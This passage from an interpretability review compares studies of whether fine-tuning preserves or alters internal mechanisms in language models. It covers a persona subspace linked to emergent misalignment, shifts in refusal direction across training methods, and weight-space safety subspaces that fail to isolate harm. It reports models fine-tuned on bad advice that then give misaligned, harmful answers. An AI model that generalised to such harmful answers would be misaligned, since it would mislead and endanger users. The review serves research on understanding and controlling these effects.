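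Pasting the fetching heads' outputs from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to theirs. These heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs already reflect any improvement in earlier steps. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can use the improved outputs, but not that the improvement began in the fetching heads. Pasting the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy considerably, so part of the improvement probably arose earlier.

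The study didn't look for subspaces within the heads' outputs. Each head in Llama-7B computes 128 numbers per token, so a head could keep its role while representing the position along different directions after fine-tuning. The successful pasting makes a large rotation unlikely, but the study didn't measure smaller rotations.

### A persona subspace and emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the effect depends on a subspace that exists before fine-tuning.

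Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same responses twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the same speaker as careful. Since the responses were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four topics, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference.

The subspaces for different topics overlapped by 0.51 on average, 657 times the k/d value for random subspaces, but that baseline is very easy for most activation subspaces to exceed. Subspaces for writing style, which Nadaf extracted in the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.80. More usefully, the shared persona subspace overlapped with the shared style subspace by only 0.18, so the two are mostly distinct.

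Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice in a narrow domain. A judge model rated 27.7% of the resulting model's answers to unrelated questions as misaligned. When Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the activations throughout training, the rate fell to 0.0%. Projecting out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers.

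These effects are large, but the training experiment has a serious confound. The projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Adherence to the trained behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0, so the model had no bad advice to generalise. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish removing a misaligned persona from removing the ability to play any bad character.

The random control was also weak because random directions carry little of the activation, and Nadaf notes that no control was matched for how much they carry. Directions drawn from real activations, as in the *Narrow Finetuning* experiment, would be a stricter control.

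A smaller experiment by Nadaf is more relevant to causal survival. Nadaf took a model that had already become misaligned and projected out the original subspace only while the model generated answers. This removed 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval of 17 to 52%, and the random control removed none. The effect may be smaller than the complete prevention seen in training because the finished model also uses other routes, or because the projection works less well on a model that hasn't trained with it. It isn't possible to tell which from this study.

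We can't turn the 36% into a retention score, because the original model gave no misaligned answers for the ablation to remove.

The study's null results limit the claim further:

- Preventing weight updates along the persona subspace, instead of removing it from the activations, had no effect (26.6% misaligned answers compared with 26.7%).
- Three attempts to remove the persona by editing the weights after training failed. In the most informative one, Nadaf extracted the persona directions again after the edit and found about 97% of them inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.
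- Nadaf's own models didn't reproduce a central finding about emergent misalignment, that insecure code does little harm if the prompt presents it as teaching material. The versions trained on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational framing gave 4.5 to 8.0%.

The first two results matter for tracking subspaces through weights because activations in the subspace strongly affected behaviour, but the weight changes that produced the misalignment mostly lay outside it. In one test, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change.

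These results all come from one model and one fine-tuning method. Nadaf also cites Drake and Eberstadt, who found that steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Such steering subtracts a fixed vector, which differs from projecting out a subspace because it can push activations past zero, creating an offset that training can compensate for.

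### The same information, read differently

The three studies above found representations or heads that kept their effect. Laubrock instead found that post-training changed how models with 4 to 12 billion parameters use information that was available throughout.

In the authorship task, probes on the models' activations separated human from AI texts well, as did simple classifiers that only counted words. The models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering their d′ by 0.34 on average across the model families.

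Post-training had the opposite effect on a second task, in which Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements were true, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on the activations could tell whether the statements were true with accuracy at or near ceiling in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. The same kind of training can therefore either disconnect a model's answers from information in its activations or connect them to it.

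Laubrock traced the change in authorship judgments by joining layers from different checkpoints and copying states between checkpoints. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the two models with a checkpoint for every training stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and depended on weights in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, copying the states of the tokens after the text, which contain the question, transferred the change, but copying the states of the text did not. Training seems to have changed how information passes from the text to the question tokens.

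Post-training sometimes changed the representation of the text too. In one of the two models, the states of the text in the lower half of the network contributed to the change in authorship judgments. For negated statements, the states of the statement contributed in all four models that Laubrock traced, strongly in one. Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changes the readout, but in several cases also changes the representation.

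This affects where to run a frozen-subspace test, because a subspace at the text's tokens could look unchanged while one at the question's tokens has lost its effect. Tsatsos's finding that probes for harmful requests transfer despite rotation is compatible with either result.

Laubrock's training experiment gives more direct evidence that fine-tuning can attach an answer to an existing representation. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in some conditions, added about 2,000 authorship judgments. When these judgments were about news texts and correctly labelled, the model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its judgments of chat messages inverted.

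A probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts in the base model helps explain the odd result, since the fine-tuned model's answers about chats matched its predictions. In the base model, the direction that separated human from AI news was apparently reversed for chats. Fine-tuning connected the model's answer to that direction, including its mistakes, while probes on the text's tokens changed little. The conditions differed only in the added judgments, so these examples caused the change. However, the experiment tests only one base model and tracks the direction with a probe rather than an intervention.

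### Refusal after different kinds of training

Studies of refusal give some of the clearest evidence that fine-tuning changes representations. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Each method started from the pretrained model and updated all its weights.

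For each resulting model, Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction by difference of means from 256 pairs of prompts. The three training methods moved the direction away from the base model's, each to a different place. In all three architectures, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell slowly from 0.8 to 0.72.

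The distance from the base model's direction is hard to interpret because the base model rarely refuses. Its difference of means may mostly reflect its detection of harmful content, while the same calculation in a trained model also captures the decision to refuse. Similarly, a model that has learned to reason first may not yet have decided, at the start of its response, whether to refuse. The directions could then differ because they measure different stages of processing.

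The study also patched individual attention heads and MLPs to see which ones promoted or suppressed refusal. In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from a head in layer 30, which suppressed refusal by 0.33 on the study's normalised scale. After SFT with reasoning, the largest effect came from the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal by 0.90. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. But the layer-30 head also suppressed refusal in these other two versions, by 0.20 and 0.15. It looks like a shared component with different strengths, which is compatible with reuse.

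Some of the differences may be noise. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the ranking of components within a single checkpoint wasn't always stable. The rank correlation was 0.93 for Gemma after SFT with reasoning, but only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO. It was at least 0.79 for every version of Qwen. The most influential components had effects that differed reliably from zero, so it is more certain that they have an effect than how they rank. Two runs of the same training method could also differ, but the study doesn't compare such runs.

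The differences between ORPO and SFT could come partly from the data, not only from the training method. SFT used 20,000 prompts, most of them harmless. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts.

Successive stages of one training run seem to preserve the refusal direction better than parallel runs do. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found almost no refusal effect in the OLMo base model, a working refusal direction after SFT, and closely aligned directions at all later stages.

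In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) make a broader claim of change. They argue that when a task is new to the model, the neurons that seem important before SFT differ drastically from those that matter afterwards, and they cite earlier studies in which the strength, structure and key components of circuits changed during tuning. They reason that causal methods can only find mechanisms that already exist, so if the model can't yet do the task, the methods still rank neurons but the ranking means little.

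They propose predicting the later ranking by fine-tuning briefly on 1% of the data, measuring how each neuron's estimated effect begins to change, and extrapolating. They report that training only the neurons chosen this way works better than training only those chosen from the original model. This supports their argument indirectly, since a neuron can be useful to train even if the finished model doesn't rely on it.

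### Subspaces that resist isolation

Some studies can't test causal survival because the intervention itself fails. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied the carry in long addition, a variable whose correct value is always known. The study compared three successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, taken after SFT, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It did not include the pretrained base model.

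Probes for the carry were about equally accurate in the SFT and final checkpoints, across layers and at several points in the calculation. To test whether the models use this information, Dalton built pairs of problems in which the carry into one column differs and only that column's digit should change. For example, if the column adds 3 and 4, an incoming carry should change the digit from 7 to 8 without affecting the next column. An intervention counted as a success only if the model then gave the complete predicted answer.

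Adding the probe directions as steering vectors didn't work. Boundless DAS did little better, succeeding on 1.6% of 64 held-out pairs in the SFT checkpoint and 12.5% in the final one. Replacing whole activations at layer 27 for the eight tokens before the column's calculation didn't succeed on any of 64 other pairs.

The two DAS figures correspond to one pair and eight pairs, so an absolute retention of 8 between the checkpoints would have a single success as its denominator. The failure of whole-activation patching is another sign that the DAS effects may be inflated, although the comparison isn't exact because the two methods may not have acted on the same layers and tokens.

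Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread over many places or represented nonlinearly, or that the interventions targeted the wrong place or variable. Another possible explanation is that the models wrote out their calculations step by step. Once a carry appeared in the text, later tokens could use that copy, which an intervention on a few activations would leave intact.

In another of Dalton's experiments, each checkpoint answered problems after reading reasoning that another checkpoint had written. All three, including the SFT checkpoint, were more accurate when given the final checkpoint's reasoning. Training therefore improved, in part, the text the model writes, which a comparison of activations on fixed text would miss.

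Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a safety subspace in the weights. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and used the main singular vectors of the difference to define a candidate subspace. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on either mathematics problems or harmful responses, and kept only the part of the new weight change inside the candidate subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, this restriction should have affected harmful and useful training differently.

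In five Llama and Qwen models, the share of the weight change that fell inside the candidate safety subspace grew steadily with the number of dimensions. That share was about the same for harmful and useful training, and about the same as for random subspaces. The candidate directions tended to make both kinds of training more effective than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive to these directions and that they have no special connection to safety.

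The candidate subspace was sometimes only slightly more effective than the random controls. With 75% of the directions, the harmfulness scores for the candidate subspace and two random controls, on a scale from 1 to 5, all lay between 3.55 and 3.66 in Llama-3.2 1B and between 1.83 and 1.92 in the smallest Qwen model.

Removing the candidate subspace didn't isolate the harm either. After fine-tuning on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, the researchers deleted the part of the weight change inside the subspace. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did with random subspaces, but performance on mathematics fell faster than it did with random subspaces.

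This is good evidence against filters that try to protect safety by blocking large weight-space directions. It is weaker evidence about whether a refusal direction exists in the activations, because singular vectors are ranked by the size of the weight change, and the largest changes need not be the ones that control refusal. The study also reports that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping regions, but this doesn't rule out a direction that controls refusal, such as the one Galichin and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B.

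### Why the two camps disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. The last column of the table gives the most important step needed to test causal survival.

| Study | What it compares | Main finding | Most important missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | Attention heads | Old heads keep their roles, new ones join | Subspaces within the heads' outputs |
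| Gupta and Gupta | Heads and one direction | Both largely preserved | Interchange with a whole-state reference |
| Nadaf | One activation subspace | Needed for learning, partly used afterwards | A control matched for activity |
| Laubrock | Probes, answers and whole states | Readout changes more than content | Intervention on the frozen base direction |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Refusal directions and components | Both depend on the training method | Intervention on the frozen base direction |
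| Dalton | Probes and learned subspaces | Information stable, control unreliable | A base effect large enough to follow |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Weight changes | No subspace specific to safety | Intervention on activations |

Coarse units, such as attention heads, survive fine-tuning more easily than fine ones, such as MLP neurons. A model has hundreds of heads but hundreds of thousands of neurons. The list of the eight most important heads can stay the same while the ranking of neurons changes, and a head can stay on the list even if its output changes. One study's finding of "the same circuit" and another's of "drastically different neurons" could therefore both be true of the same fine-tuned model.

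The studies also differ in what the model could do before fine-tuning. Llama-7B already tracked entities with 66% accuracy, and Gupta and Gupta's starting model already followed the text in more than half of cases, so both had a mechanism that training could strengthen. Pretrained models rarely refuse, and Chen, Zhu and Wang's argument concerns tasks that the model can't yet perform. In those cases, the base model has no effect whose survival can be tested. Studies that can run the test have to choose behaviours that already exist, which makes them more likely to find reuse.

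An intermediate case is a model that has the representation but not the behaviour. Ward and colleagues' base-model direction for backtracking made only the fine-tuned model backtrack, and Laubrock's news direction began to affect answers only after training. These cases count as reuse if we track the direction, but as change if we track its effect on the output, which was absent before.

The starting point and the amount of training also matter. Gupta and Gupta and Nadaf began with instruction-tuned models and trained them further on narrow data. Nguyen and colleagues began with pretrained models and updated all the weights. Finding a stable direction in the first setting is compatible with finding a moving one in the second, but no study here varies the starting point while keeping the behaviour and method fixed.

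Behaviour can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't correspond closely to the geometry. DPO raised how often the model followed the text from about 58% to 96%, while the direction's cosine similarity to its starting position stayed near 0.97. A small change in how strongly activations move along a fixed direction, or in how later layers use that direction, is enough to change the answers substantially.
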